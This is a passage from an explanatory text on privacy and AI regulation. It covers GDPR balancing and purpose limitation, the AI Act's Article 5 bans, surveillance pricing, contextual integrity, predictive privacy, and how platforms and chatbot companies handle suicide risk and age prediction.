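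Cornelißen and the privacy group noyb disagree about what the new article means. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the balancing test, because that is part of Article 6(1)(f), and adds that people could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Health data and other sensitive data could appear in training sets only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found or, if they could not, keep it out of the model's outputs. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the article would presume that an AI company's interests prevail, even over those of people who were never its customers. It thinks the safeguards restate existing duties. If Cornelißen is right, the article mainly settles the first condition, which most AI companies could already meet, but if noyb is right, it largely removes the third.

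### What the AI Act bans outright

Balancing case by case is slow, and the first balance is struck by the party that wants to go ahead. Article 5 of the AI Act takes some practices out of its hands. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Five of its bans show how differently a legislature can use the idea of harm:

| Practice | What triggers the ban | Is harm part of the definition? |
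|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, or exploiting a vulnerability | Distorting someone's behaviour | Yes: significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Social scoring | Treating people worse because of a score | Partly: the treatment must be out of context, unjustified or disproportionate |
| Crime prediction | Relying only on profiling or personality traits | No |
| Face scraping | Building a face recognition database by untargeted collection | No |
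| Emotion inference | Inferring emotions at work or in education | No, but there is an exception for medical or safety reasons |

(Article 5 also bans some systems that infer traits such as religion from biometric data, restricts live face recognition by the police and, since the July 2026 amendment, covers sexual images.)

The manipulation ban requires the most proof. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or someone else. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A loan company's chatbot that works out which customers are desperate and pushes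 them into debts they cannot repay could well qualify. A chatbot that flatters people into buying slightly more expensive shoes probably would not, since the harm is too small.

The harm in social scoring lies in how people treat someone who gets a bad score. Suppose a letting agency turns a man down because software has rated him unreliable, partly because of his arguments in an online gaming forum. The forum has nothing to do with renting a flat, so the ban would probably cover this use of the score. A score based on his rent payment record is much easier to defend, though refusing him for life over one late payment could still be disproportionate. If a score only gave people extra benefits, the ban would not obviously apply, unless everyone else ended up worse off by comparison.

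Article 5 bans using an AI system to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality. A system may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The law firm Freshfields stresses that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The word "solely" is one reason, because a company could add one weak fact to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

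The face scraping ban comes closest to a ban on a capability. It forbids anyone to create or expand a face recognition database by untargeted collection of images from the internet or security cameras. A charity that did this to find missing children would break the ban too, even if it succeeded. The reason is presumably that such a database threatens the anonymity of everyone in it, and few of them could ever show how it had harmed them. Unlike lawsuits such as the one against TransUnion, the ban can be enforced before a damaging disclosure occurs.

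### Emotion inference at work and the medical or safety exception

The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education has applied since 2 February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out that the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban. It covers placing such systems on the market, putting them into service for this purpose or using them, "except where the use is intended for medical or safety reasons" (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This exception is the clearest beneficiary clause in the Act, because the same software used on the same employee can be banned or permitted depending only on the reason for its use.

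The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the exception narrowly. They do not bind the courts, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them. Medical use means therapeutic use of devices approved as medical devices under EU law. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to catch thieves. The employer must show that the system is objectively necessary, regardless of the employer's own needs, and must consider less intrusive alternatives. It must also limit how long the system runs and whom it covers, and it may not use the data for anything else.

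The exception does not cover monitoring staff for stress or burnout. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that it excludes systems that detect general aspects of wellbeing, so a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited. The guidelines rule out such a system even if the employer sincerely wants to catch burnout early and some staff might get help sooner. On the aim reading, the employer's sincere aim would make this a use for its staff.

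There is a good case for this. An employer that learns who is close to burnout can use that knowledge to pass them over for promotion, and the call handler cannot check what her manager does with the information. Employers could also call almost any monitoring a wellbeing programme, so the exception would leave the ban with little effect. Without it, some employees lose help they would have welcomed from employers who would have behaved well. But the call handler can still keep her own mood diary at home, and the employer can ask its staff how they are or give them less work.

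The guidelines still allow some uses at work, including systems that help employees with autism or make work more accessible to people who are blind or deaf. They also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results do not go to human resources and cannot affect her assessment or promotion. So the call handler could practise difficult calls with software that told her when she sounded irritated, provided her manager never saw the results. This looks like the beneficiary test applied even outside the medical exception. The guidelines rely not only on the training being meant to help her but also on keeping the results from people who could use them against her, and an inspector can check who receives the results much more easily than an employer's motives.

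The safety half of the exception fits the beneficiary test less well, because a system that protects life may protect someone other than the employee. For example, if a system reliably detected panic in a crane operator, stopping the crane might save the people below but lead to the operator losing their job. The exception might cover this if the employer had no gentler way to prevent accidents. But then "for safety" would mean the safety of people on the ground, even though the system harmed the operator.

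The ban also has gaps that have little to do with who benefits. CMS, another law firm, lists several uses that fall outside it. One is inferring emotions from written text, so an employer may be able to score the transcript of a call but not the sound. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so an airline may check whether its pilots are tired. A call centre may also track its customers' emotions by voice, even though the ban protects the call handler on the same recording. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies another gap. The Act's definition of emotion recognition systems covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicted from an employee's voice that she intended to resign might therefore fall outside the ban.

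### Surveillance pricing

No item in Article 5 deals with prices. **Surveillance pricing** means using a shopper's personal data to decide what price to show her. If a shop charges her more because it has worked out that she will pay it, the harm is simple, since she loses money. But she may not know it has happened, and often nobody outside the shop could tell her.

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published initial findings from a study of companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that sell pricing tools and advice. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements, and items left in an online basket. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, a shopper whom the software identifies as a new parent sees more expensive baby thermometers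 at the top of her search results. The staff described what the tools could do but did not measure how often shoppers paid more or how much more they paid.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in effect since November 2025, requires most businesses that set prices by algorithm using customers' personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can cost up to $1,000. A retailers' association argued that the law violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The retailers still had a point about the label, though not a constitutional one, because a shopper who gets a discount sees the same words as one who pays extra, and neither learns whether the shop used her data for her or against her.

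Prices alone do not settle the question either. Suppose two shops each buy coats for €30 and have 100 customers. Keen customers would pay up to €100, and the rest would pay up to €60. Each shop can charge €95, €55, or a personal price based on what it knows about the customer.

| | Shop A: 70 keen customers, 30 others | Shop B: 20 keen customers, 80 others |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if everyone sees €95 | 70 × €65 = €4,550 | 20 × €65 = €1,300 |
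| Profit if everyone sees €55 | 100 × €25 = €2,500 | 100 × €25 = €2,500 |
| Best single price for the shop | €95 | €55 |
| Profit with personal prices | €5,300 | €3,300 |
| Effect on keen customers | None | Each pays €40 more |
| Effect on the others | Each can now buy a coat, at €5 less than they would have paid | None |

Both shops run the same software and charge the same two prices. In shop A, nobody loses and 30 people get a coat they would otherwise have gone without. In shop B, 20 people lose €40 each and only the shop gains. A keen customer who pays €95 cannot tell which shop she is in. To find out, she would need to know what the shop would have charged everyone without the data, which depends on its costs and its other customers. If a rival nearby sells the same coat for €55, neither shop can charge €95 for long.

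Real cases can be more mixed, and the verdict depends on the baseline, as with the lender's scoring model. The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra studied prices at ZipRecruiter, an American recruitment site that charged small businesses $99 a month to look for staff. In an experiment, the site showed new customers random prices between $19 and $399, and the economists used the results to work out the most profitable single price and a set of personal prices. Compared with the best single price, personal prices raised the expected profit by 19 per cent and left customers worse off in total, though more than 60 per cent of them would have paid less. But the best single price was far above $99, so most customers would have paid more under personal prices than the site had been charging.

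Applying the harm test to these gains and losses requires figures that the companies usually hold. Outsiders can detect that prices differ more easily than they can learn why. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which 437 volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart. About three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the differences reached 23 per cent. Instacart replied that it was running random price tests that did not use personal data, a claim the volunteers could not have checked from their own screens. It ended the tests later that month. A regulator that can demand records, as the FTC can, could compare what people paid with what the company expected to charge if it set a single price.

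The GDPR's balancing test would cover some of these cases. Financial loss and weaker negotiating power are among the consequences the EDPB listed in 2024, and few people expect a shop to study them to charge them more. The necessity condition offers limited protection because it depends on how the shop describes its interest. A shop does not need personal prices if its interest is "selling coats", but it does if its interest is "charging each customer what she is willing to pay".

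A legislature could also apply what seems to be the simplest form of the beneficiary test, forbidding shops to use personal data to raise a price but still allowing discounts. Shop B could get around this rule by setting its official price at €95 and giving 80 of its customers €40 off. Everyone would pay what they paid before, but every use of personal data would appear to be for the customer. To prevent this, the law would have to define the ordinary price, perhaps by requiring that a certain share of customers pay it.

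Even perfect figures would not show whether the people who lose money can afford to. People pay more when they are in a hurry or have nowhere else to go, not only when they are richer. A parent whose baby has a fever at midnight will pay more for a thermometer than a wealthier person who is just browsing. This weakens one defense of personalized prices, made by some economists, that richer people are often willing to pay more and so the extra charge may fall on those who can bear it.

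## Purpose limitation: keeping data to its original use

Under purpose limitation, a regulator assessing a personalized price can start from the reason the shop gave for collecting the shopper's data. The regulator doesn't have to estimate what she would have paid otherwise, as it would to decide whether the price harmed her. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) gives the example of a shop that delivers boxes of organic vegetables. The shop may use a customer's address every week, because she gave it for deliveries. But if the shop secretly detects whether she has an Apple or a Windows computer and gives bigger discounts to Windows users, the new purpose is obviously incompatible with the original one.

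### The two halves of the rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows an organisation to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The organisation may not then process the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

The organisation must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to show what they include. According to the Working Party, phrases like "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague. A purpose is explicit if the organisation expresses it clearly enough for its staff, its customers and the regulator to understand it the same way. A legitimate purpose must comply with the law in general, including employment and consumer law. If a company's privacy notice does not match its practice, regulators should work out the real purpose from the facts.

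The ban on incompatible use allows some new purposes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that the rule is meant to manage the risks of processing by limiting what organisations may do with the data. A new purpose that adds little risk and is close to the old one may therefore be acceptable. An incompatible use is still allowed if the person consents to it, or if a law that meets certain conditions permits it. The GDPR also treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards.

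### Heart-rate data and the five factors

Suppose a company sells a watch that measures the wearer's heart rate and warns her of arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. Two years later, a university asks for the company's records to study how arrhythmia develops, and an insurer asks for each wearer's record to set her life insurance premium.

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. They closely follow the Working Party's opinion on an older directive, though that opinion combined two of the factors into one.

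The first factor is the link between the purposes. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* reports that the EU's Court of Justice requires a "concrete, coherent and sufficiently close link". The study has a fairly close link, since it could improve the warnings. The insurer's purpose, charging the wearer for a heart risk, is very different from warning her about it, even though both concern her heart.

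The context of collection includes the relationship between the person and the organisation, and what she could reasonably expect. She bought the watch to look after her health, so she might not be surprised if its data were used in a medical study, but she would hardly expect its data to go to an insurer. The Working Party notes that people may expect stricter confidentiality from services that record their lives in detail. The test is also stricter if she had little choice about giving the data, for example because her employer required her to wear the watch.

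Heart-rate records used to detect arrhythmia are health data, which counts against both requests. The more sensitive data is, the fewer new uses are acceptable.

The consequences for the person can be good or bad, and include distress at losing control over information. The study will probably not affect a particular wearer, although she might one day benefit from better treatment. The insurer's use could cost her money for years, or save her money if her heart is healthy. The Working Party counts both negative and uncertain consequences against a new use.

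Finally, safeguards can partly make up for a change of purpose. The university can replace names with codes and publish only totals. It can also adopt what the Working Party calls "functional separation", ensuring that nobody uses the research data to make decisions about the people in it. The insurer cannot do this, because it wants the data in order to make a decision about the wearer. According to the Working Party, an organisation that wants to analyse individual customers and then make decisions about them will almost always need their consent.

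The study is therefore probably compatible with the original purpose, but using the data to set the premium almost certainly is not. Even the study would need its own exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data, such as the wearer's explicit consent or a law on research.

Under functional separation, the Working Party writes, safeguards should prevent any relevant effect on particular individuals, "either negative or positive". If the researchers noticed signs of a dangerous condition in one wearer's record, this reading would stop them from warning her unless she had authorised it. Research therefore gets special treatment because it leaves the people in the data alone, not because it benefits them. Some historical research cannot meet this standard, since historians trying to identify informers need their names. The Working Party accepts the use of identifiable data where research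 would otherwise be impossible, but it notes that revealing that a dead person was a collaborator can still hurt his family.

### How much the person's interests count

The person's interests count mainly as part of the consequences, which are only one of five factors. The Working Party's examples show that these interests can decide the outcome but often do not.

In one example, a car manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault and asks the national vehicle registry for the owners' addresses. The owners gave their details to register their cars, but the Working Party thinks this new use is probably compatible with that purpose, largely because a warning is in the owners' direct interests. A contract also bars the manufacturer from using the addresses for marketing.

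In another example, a supermarket searches its loyalty card records for customers who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food. As part of a government campaign, it posts them health advice and offers them appointments at a local clinic. Some customers might benefit a great deal. But the Working Party has serious doubts about this use of the data, even if it is well intended, because customers would not expect it, some would feel singled out, and the supermarket could put leaflets in its shops instead.

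A use can also be compatible when it goes against the person's interests. An electricity network with suitable safeguards may analyse smart meter readings to catch customers who tamper with their meters, because this is closely linked to the original purpose of charging people for their electricity. Police use of the same readings to find indoor cannabis farms is incompatible and needs a specific law. Both uses are bad for the people they catch, so the difference lies mostly in how closely each is linked to the original purpose.

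One example comes much closer to a beneficiary test. A woman fails a medical examination for a job in a government department. Two years later another department offers her a job, obtains the old result without telling her and rejects her. The Working Party considers this use incompatible with the original purpose and suggests that the departments could agree to share only the results of candidates who passed. Those candidates would be spared another examination, and those who had failed would get a second chance. But if the second department knows that a candidate took the examination and no certificate arrives, it can guess that the candidate failed.

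### Laws that list the permitted purposes

As with the legitimate-interests test, the organisation that wants to use the data is the first to apply the compatibility test. A legislature can partly avoid this practical problem by listing the permitted purposes itself.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 applies purpose limitation to companies that compile reports on consumers, such as credit bureaus. They may supply a report only to someone with a "permissible purpose", such as deciding on a loan, a job or an insurance policy. Finding a former partner's address is not one. Many permitted uses can still work against the consumer's interests, since lenders often read reports to decide whom to refuse. The law therefore also requires a company that turns someone down because of a report to tell them, and it lets them dispute any errors. An employer needs the person's written permission to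 obtain a report, and a credit bureau needs their consent before it gives an insurer their medical information.

Whether the law applies also depends on who holds the data. The law does not treat a company's account of its own dealings with a customer as a consumer report, so the watch company might be able to sell its records directly to an insurer without breaking this law. A data broker that combined those records with others would find it harder to sell them under this law. In a similar case, General Motors sold data on customers' driving, including hard braking and speeding, to companies that compile consumer reports, and insurers used those reports to set premiums. The FTC took action in January 2025, but it objected mainly that General Motors had misled drivers and had not obtained proper consent. The law already listed pricing insurance as a permissible purpose.

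HIPAA's three permitted purposes are treatment, payment and "health care operations", the last of which includes setting insurance premiums. HIPAA therefore lets a health insurer use the medical records it already holds for pricing, although other laws limit how much it may charge sick people. Research is not one of the three purposes and usually needs the patient's written permission or a waiver from a review board. The GDPR does almost the opposite, generally making it easier to reuse data for research than for pricing.

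The United Kingdom combines a compatibility test with a list of approved purposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 8A into the UK's version of the GDPR. The article keeps five similar factors but treats certain purposes as compatible in every case, including research and those listed in an annex. The annex includes responding to emergencies, protecting vulnerable people, detecting crime and collecting tax. Some of these uses help the data subject and others can lead to her imprisonment, so the list does not consistently reflect her interests. Ministers can add to the annex with Parliament's approval, but only to protect certain public interests.

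A stricter rule applies to data collected on the basis of consent. If the watch company relied on consent, it would have to ask each wearer again before giving her records to researchers. It could give them to the police without asking her if the purpose was in the annex and the company could not reasonably be expected to get her consent. The rule therefore protects her better against research use than against police use, although research is less likely to hurt her.

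The four laws treat the two requests for heart data quite differently:

| Law | Medical research | Insurance premium |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably compatible, with safeguards | Almost certainly needs her consent |
| UK law, if the company relied on consent | Needs new consent | Needs new consent |
| HIPAA, for records a health insurer already holds | Needs her permission or a board's waiver | Permitted as "operations" |
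| Fair Credit Reporting Act, for a consumer report | Not listed, so she would have to request it | Listed, but medical information needs her consent |

A list is easier to apply than five factors and gives companies less room to argue. But legislators have to foresee the uses they want to allow, and an entry as broad as "operations" can cover uses few patients would expect.

### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of research

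In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that reusing data for research should automatically count as compatible with the original purpose, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. The proposal is not yet law. The GDPR already favours research, but the Working Party had read the similar rule in the older directive as leaving room to weigh all the circumstances. A note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirms that researchers would not have to apply the Article 6(4) test as well.

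More would then depend on what counts as research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) points out that neither the GDPR's articles nor any other EU law defines the term. The Commission's proposed definition would allow research to have a commercial aim, so an insurer that studied the heart-rate records to design a new pricing formula might call its work research.

According to Stevens & Bolton, the EU's data protection authorities want a more precise definition of research, one that requires a systematic method, independent researchers, and transparent, verifiable results. An insurer that kept its formula secret would probably fail the last condition. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, Science Europe also wants the definition to depend on method, because it worries that a definition focused on innovation would leave out basic research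 and attempts to reproduce earlier results.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity" explains why a new use of data can be wrong even if nobody loses anything by it. She sets it out most fully in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. People share information in particular social settings, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship, and each setting has norms about where information may go. A flow that breaks those norms is at least a prima facie violation of privacy.

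Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. For example, a patient may tell her doctor about her chest pains in confidence. If the doctor asks a cardiologist for advice, the recipient changes but the flow still fits the norms of medicine, whereas telling the patient's employer would violate them. Changing only the terms can also violate the norms. Most people would object, for instance, if the cardiologist paid for the information.

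Asking whether a flow of data breaks a norm differs from asking who benefits from it. When a school sends a pupil's poor grades to a university she has applied to, the flow works against her interests but breaks no norm. Suppose instead that a doctor breaks confidentiality and tells a patient's daughter that her mother has stopped taking her heart pills. The daughter persuades her mother to start again, and her mother lives longer. The disclosure benefited the patient but still violated the norms of the clinic.

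Interests matter in Nissenbaum's theory when established norms are bad or new technology creates information flows that no norm covers. In those cases, she would compare how the old and new practices affect everyone's interests, what they mean for values such as fairness and freedom, and how well they serve the aims of the setting. Medical confidentiality does well on this comparison because patients who could not rely on it might hide their symptoms. The comparison concerns the practice as a whole, so it can support confidentiality even when breaking it would help the patient.

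Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply when people disagree about which setting a data flow belongs to. The watch company might compare itself to a seller of kitchen scales, while the wearer thinks of it as something like a clinic. Nissenbaum can examine the norms behind each comparison, but choosing between them may require the same weighing of interests that the harm test requires.

Reuse within a single company is another awkward case, because the data need not go to anyone new. The watch company might, for example, study the wearer's pulse to find out which advertisements excited her. Nissenbaum could say that the wearer shared her pulse on the condition that the company used it only for warnings, and count that condition as part of the transmission principle. But purpose limitation covers the case more directly. The five features are still useful for checking other flows, and researchers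 have built tests of language models around them.

### When a model learns from some people and judges others

Purpose limitation works best when an organisation collects data about a person and later uses it for something else. With AI models, the people whose data goes into training are often not the people affected by the result.

Suppose the university trains a model on the records of 50,000 wearers to predict heart failure from a short pulse reading, then licenses the model to a life insurer. A man who has never owned the watch applies for a policy and gives the insurer a pulse reading, as the application form requires. The wearers' data went to research, which was compatible with its original purpose. The insurer uses the man's reading to set his premium, which is why he gave it. The rule therefore gives little reason to object to either use. But the insurer can now charge him more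 because of what the model learned from the data of people who wanted to help medicine.

A trained model may also contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not restrict the model itself. The EDPB said in 2024 that this has to be checked case by case, because some models can reproduce parts of their training data. Even if the GDPR did apply to the model, it would mainly protect the wearers, not the man.

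The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that the man has a privacy interest here too. In his account of "predictive privacy", someone can violate a person's privacy by using other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person without their knowledge or against their will, even if the prediction is wrong. Mühlhoff also warns of a "prediction gap" between a statistical pattern and the individual. A model can estimate how often something happens to people who resemble the man, but anyone who treats that estimate as a fact about him is betting that he fits the pattern.

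Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 applicants will develop heart failure. The model flags 80 per cent of them (400 people) and 10 per cent of the other 9,500 (950 people). Only about 30 per cent of the 1,350 people flagged will develop the disease, so an employer that rejected them all as future heart patients would be wrong about most of them. The insurer's use is easier to defend because it is pricing a risk, and the flagged group is much more likely to make a claim. Among the people not flagged, only 100 in 8,650, or about 1.2 per cent, will develop the disease.

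Predictive privacy might also cover too much. Doctors constantly use other patients' data to predict what will happen to the patient they are treating. The condition about knowledge and will excludes most of these cases, but it relies on consent, which has familiar problems. For example, the man may know about the prediction and agree to it because every insurer requires one.

Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier have proposed a rule that does not depend on his consent. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), they argue that the law should regulate the trained model as well as the data. Anyone who trains a model would have to state its purpose, such as medical care, and nobody could use the model for anything else. That purpose would also have to match the one the training data was collected for. The university could share its model with hospitals, but the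 insurer could not use it to set premiums. The rule would protect the man even if the model contained no personal data.

The proposal works much better for a model that predicts heart failure than for a general-purpose language model, which can translate a letter, write a program and guess a stranger's illness from their messages. A purpose like "processing language" would be as vague as the phrases the Working Party rejects, while a narrow purpose would rule out most of what people use the model for. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) discusses an early version of this objection, that designers cannot identify every relevant purpose in advance, and mentions GPT-2, an early language model that developers could adapt to particular fields.

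One solution is to attach the purpose to each product built on the model, as the AI Act does with a system's "intended purpose". Another is to list forbidden uses, as AI companies do in their usage policies. Either would probably work better for general-purpose models, but neither keeps the purpose tied to the people whose writing is in the training data, who may have shared it for reasons unrelated to any of the products.

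The proposal can also block uses that help people. If an advertising company trained a good depression detector, a strict rule would stop the woman with the mood diary from using it because it was built for advertising, even though it would now serve her interests. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks the law starts from the wrong relationship. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes "vertical" relations, between a person and the organisation that collects her data, from "horizontal" relations, between people who share a relevant feature. Consent, loyalty and purpose limitation mostly concern vertical relations. But much of the value of data comes from what it reveals about other people. A wearer's pulse is useful to the insurer because it helps predict the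 heart health of people like her.

On this view, giving each wearer more control over her own record will not solve the problem. Her choice affects the man, who has no say in it, and her refusal would make little difference, as with Target's pregnancy scores. Paying her for the data could even make things worse for him, because more people would sell. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which kinds of data collection and use are justified, taking account of everyone affected. These institutions might require people to contribute data for a purpose like public health but forbid them from selling the same data to insurers.

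This fits the facts about AI models better than a theory about individual data subjects, but it protects individuals less. A majority with healthy hearts might vote for cheaper life insurance at the expense of the minority with weak ones. Viljoen wants institutions to consider whether a use reinforces unfair inequality, and she does not think every use a majority favours is just. The institutions would then have to decide which inequalities are unfair, including whether a man with a weak heart should pay more for life insurance. It is also unclear who should vote when a company in one country trains a model on people in a second and sells it in a third.

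## Protecting people who have not agreed

The supermarket that posted health advice to customers who bought a lot of alcohol was trying to help people who had not asked for help. Software that scans people's words for signs of suicide risk does the same with much more at stake. The consent test counts against it, because those people have not agreed. The beneficiary test may count in its favour, because someone who reaches a suicidal person in time can save her life. **Paternalism** is interfering with a person for her own good without her agreement.

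### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill argues, others should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

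Feinberg later developed the view now known as soft paternalism. It allows others to stop someone from harming herself if her choice is not really voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows them to overrule a voluntary, informed choice. A hard paternalist could send the insurer's letter to the customer who had chosen not to know about her disease, while a soft paternalist could only check that she understood what she was turning down.

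Soft paternalism is enough to justify much suicide prevention, because many suicidal crises pass. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The finding supports stopping someone who is about to jump, but it is weaker support for acting on a worrying message, since most people who write one are not that close to an attempt. Soft paternalism also gives less reason to stop a terminally ill man who has thought calmly about his death for months.

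The law often uses a best-interests standard for people who cannot decide for themselves. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires anyone who decides for an adult without capacity to act in that adult's best interests, take account of their wishes and values, and consider less restrictive options. But the Act presumes that adults have capacity, and neither an unwise decision nor a depression score proves that they lack it.

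The GDPR has a similar exception. An organisation may process health data without consent to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This covers a hospital treating an unconscious patient, but it does not seem to cover a company that scans the posts of millions of adults, nearly all of whom could answer if asked for consent.

### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014 the Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline, launched a Twitter app called Samaritans Radar. A subscriber gave the app access to her account, and it scanned the tweets of everyone she followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed her a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond. It did not notify the people who wrote the tweets. With only a few thousand subscribers, the app scanned the tweets of well over a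 million accounts.

Many who protested had mental health problems themselves and used Twitter to talk to others like them. They pointed out that a bully or former partner could subscribe and learn when their target was most vulnerable. Some locked their accounts or stopped tweeting about how they felt. The charity answered that the tweets were already public. It offered an opt-out, but people who distrusted the scan had to give the charity their account names to use it.

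The Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it for good in March 2015. The UK's data protection regulator concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law.

Nobody doubted that the charity wanted to help, so the app passes the test if the test is about a system's aim. Its main fault was sending alerts to anyone who had signed up, whether or not the person in distress trusted them. The tweets were public, but few followers would have noticed all of them without the app drawing their attention to them. It is unknown whether the app helped anyone in the nine days it ran.

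### Facebook's detection system

In March 2017, Facebook began testing software in the United States to find suicidal posts, and that November it extended the system to most of the world outside the European Union. Users could not opt out of the system, which scored posts and live videos partly based on comments such as "Are you OK?". Human reviewers checked those it flagged and could show the person who posted them advice and helpline numbers or, if the danger seemed immediate, call the local emergency services.

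A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. That figure does not show how many were in danger or what happened to them. In December 2018 the *New York Times* described a case in Ohio in which a police officer, alerted by Facebook, found a woman who said she was not planning to hurt herself. He told her she had to go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody. She may have been hiding her intentions, or Facebook's reviewers may have misread her. In 2019 the researchers Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised Facebook for running what amounted to a public health programme without the openness expected in medicine.

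Facebook linked the European exclusion to privacy law. In 2020 it brought a limited version to Europe on Instagram, where the software could hide harmful posts but could not send them to human reviewers who might call for help. European users therefore kept more privacy but lost a chance of being rescued. Comparing suicide attempts in places with and without the full system might have shown whether it worked, but Facebook does not seem to have published such a comparison.

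### What chatbot companies do about self-harm

People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025).

The mildest response is to answer well, as when ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for self-harm, offers local helplines and encourages people to contact someone they trust. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. A few weeks later Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled explicit talk of suicide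 better than before but consistently missed other mental health conditions in teenagers. According to Education Week (2025), Meta replied that the test predated important updates and that its AI systems are trained to direct teenagers to expert support.

OpenAI has been reluctant to call the police about users who may hurt themselves. *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, ruled out such referrals because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, still mentions notifying the police only about risks to others. This division resembles Mill's view that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to coerce a competent adult. However, OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) allows the company to disclose data if it believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious injury, and that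 person could be the user.

*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option that OpenAI added for adults in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, which OpenAI aims to have done within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

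This setting largely removes the conflict between consent and benefit for people who sign up. A woman can decide while she is well what should happen if she becomes unwell, and who should be told. But she can remove the contact at any time, including during a crisis. The setting doesn't help people who never find it, and Chatterjee (2026) warns in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

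### Age prediction and alerts to parents

Children are the usual exception to arguments against paternalism, so a company that wants to treat them differently has to know which users are children. OpenAI uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18, and moves those it takes for teenagers to a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that the system now keeps checking for new signals. The restricted version will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems, even from teenagers who show no sign of violent intent.

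An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can prove her age through an outside company, Persona, but she must then hand over more data because of an inference she never agreed to. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software recognises 90 per cent of them but misjudges 5 per cent of adults. It will restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of those restricted will be adults. This may be acceptable if the restrictions are light and the error is easy to correct. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict as much as OpenAI assumes.

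Parents can link their ChatGPT accounts to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers find signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Unlinking the accounts stops future alerts. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, a teenager can do this, but the parent finds out.

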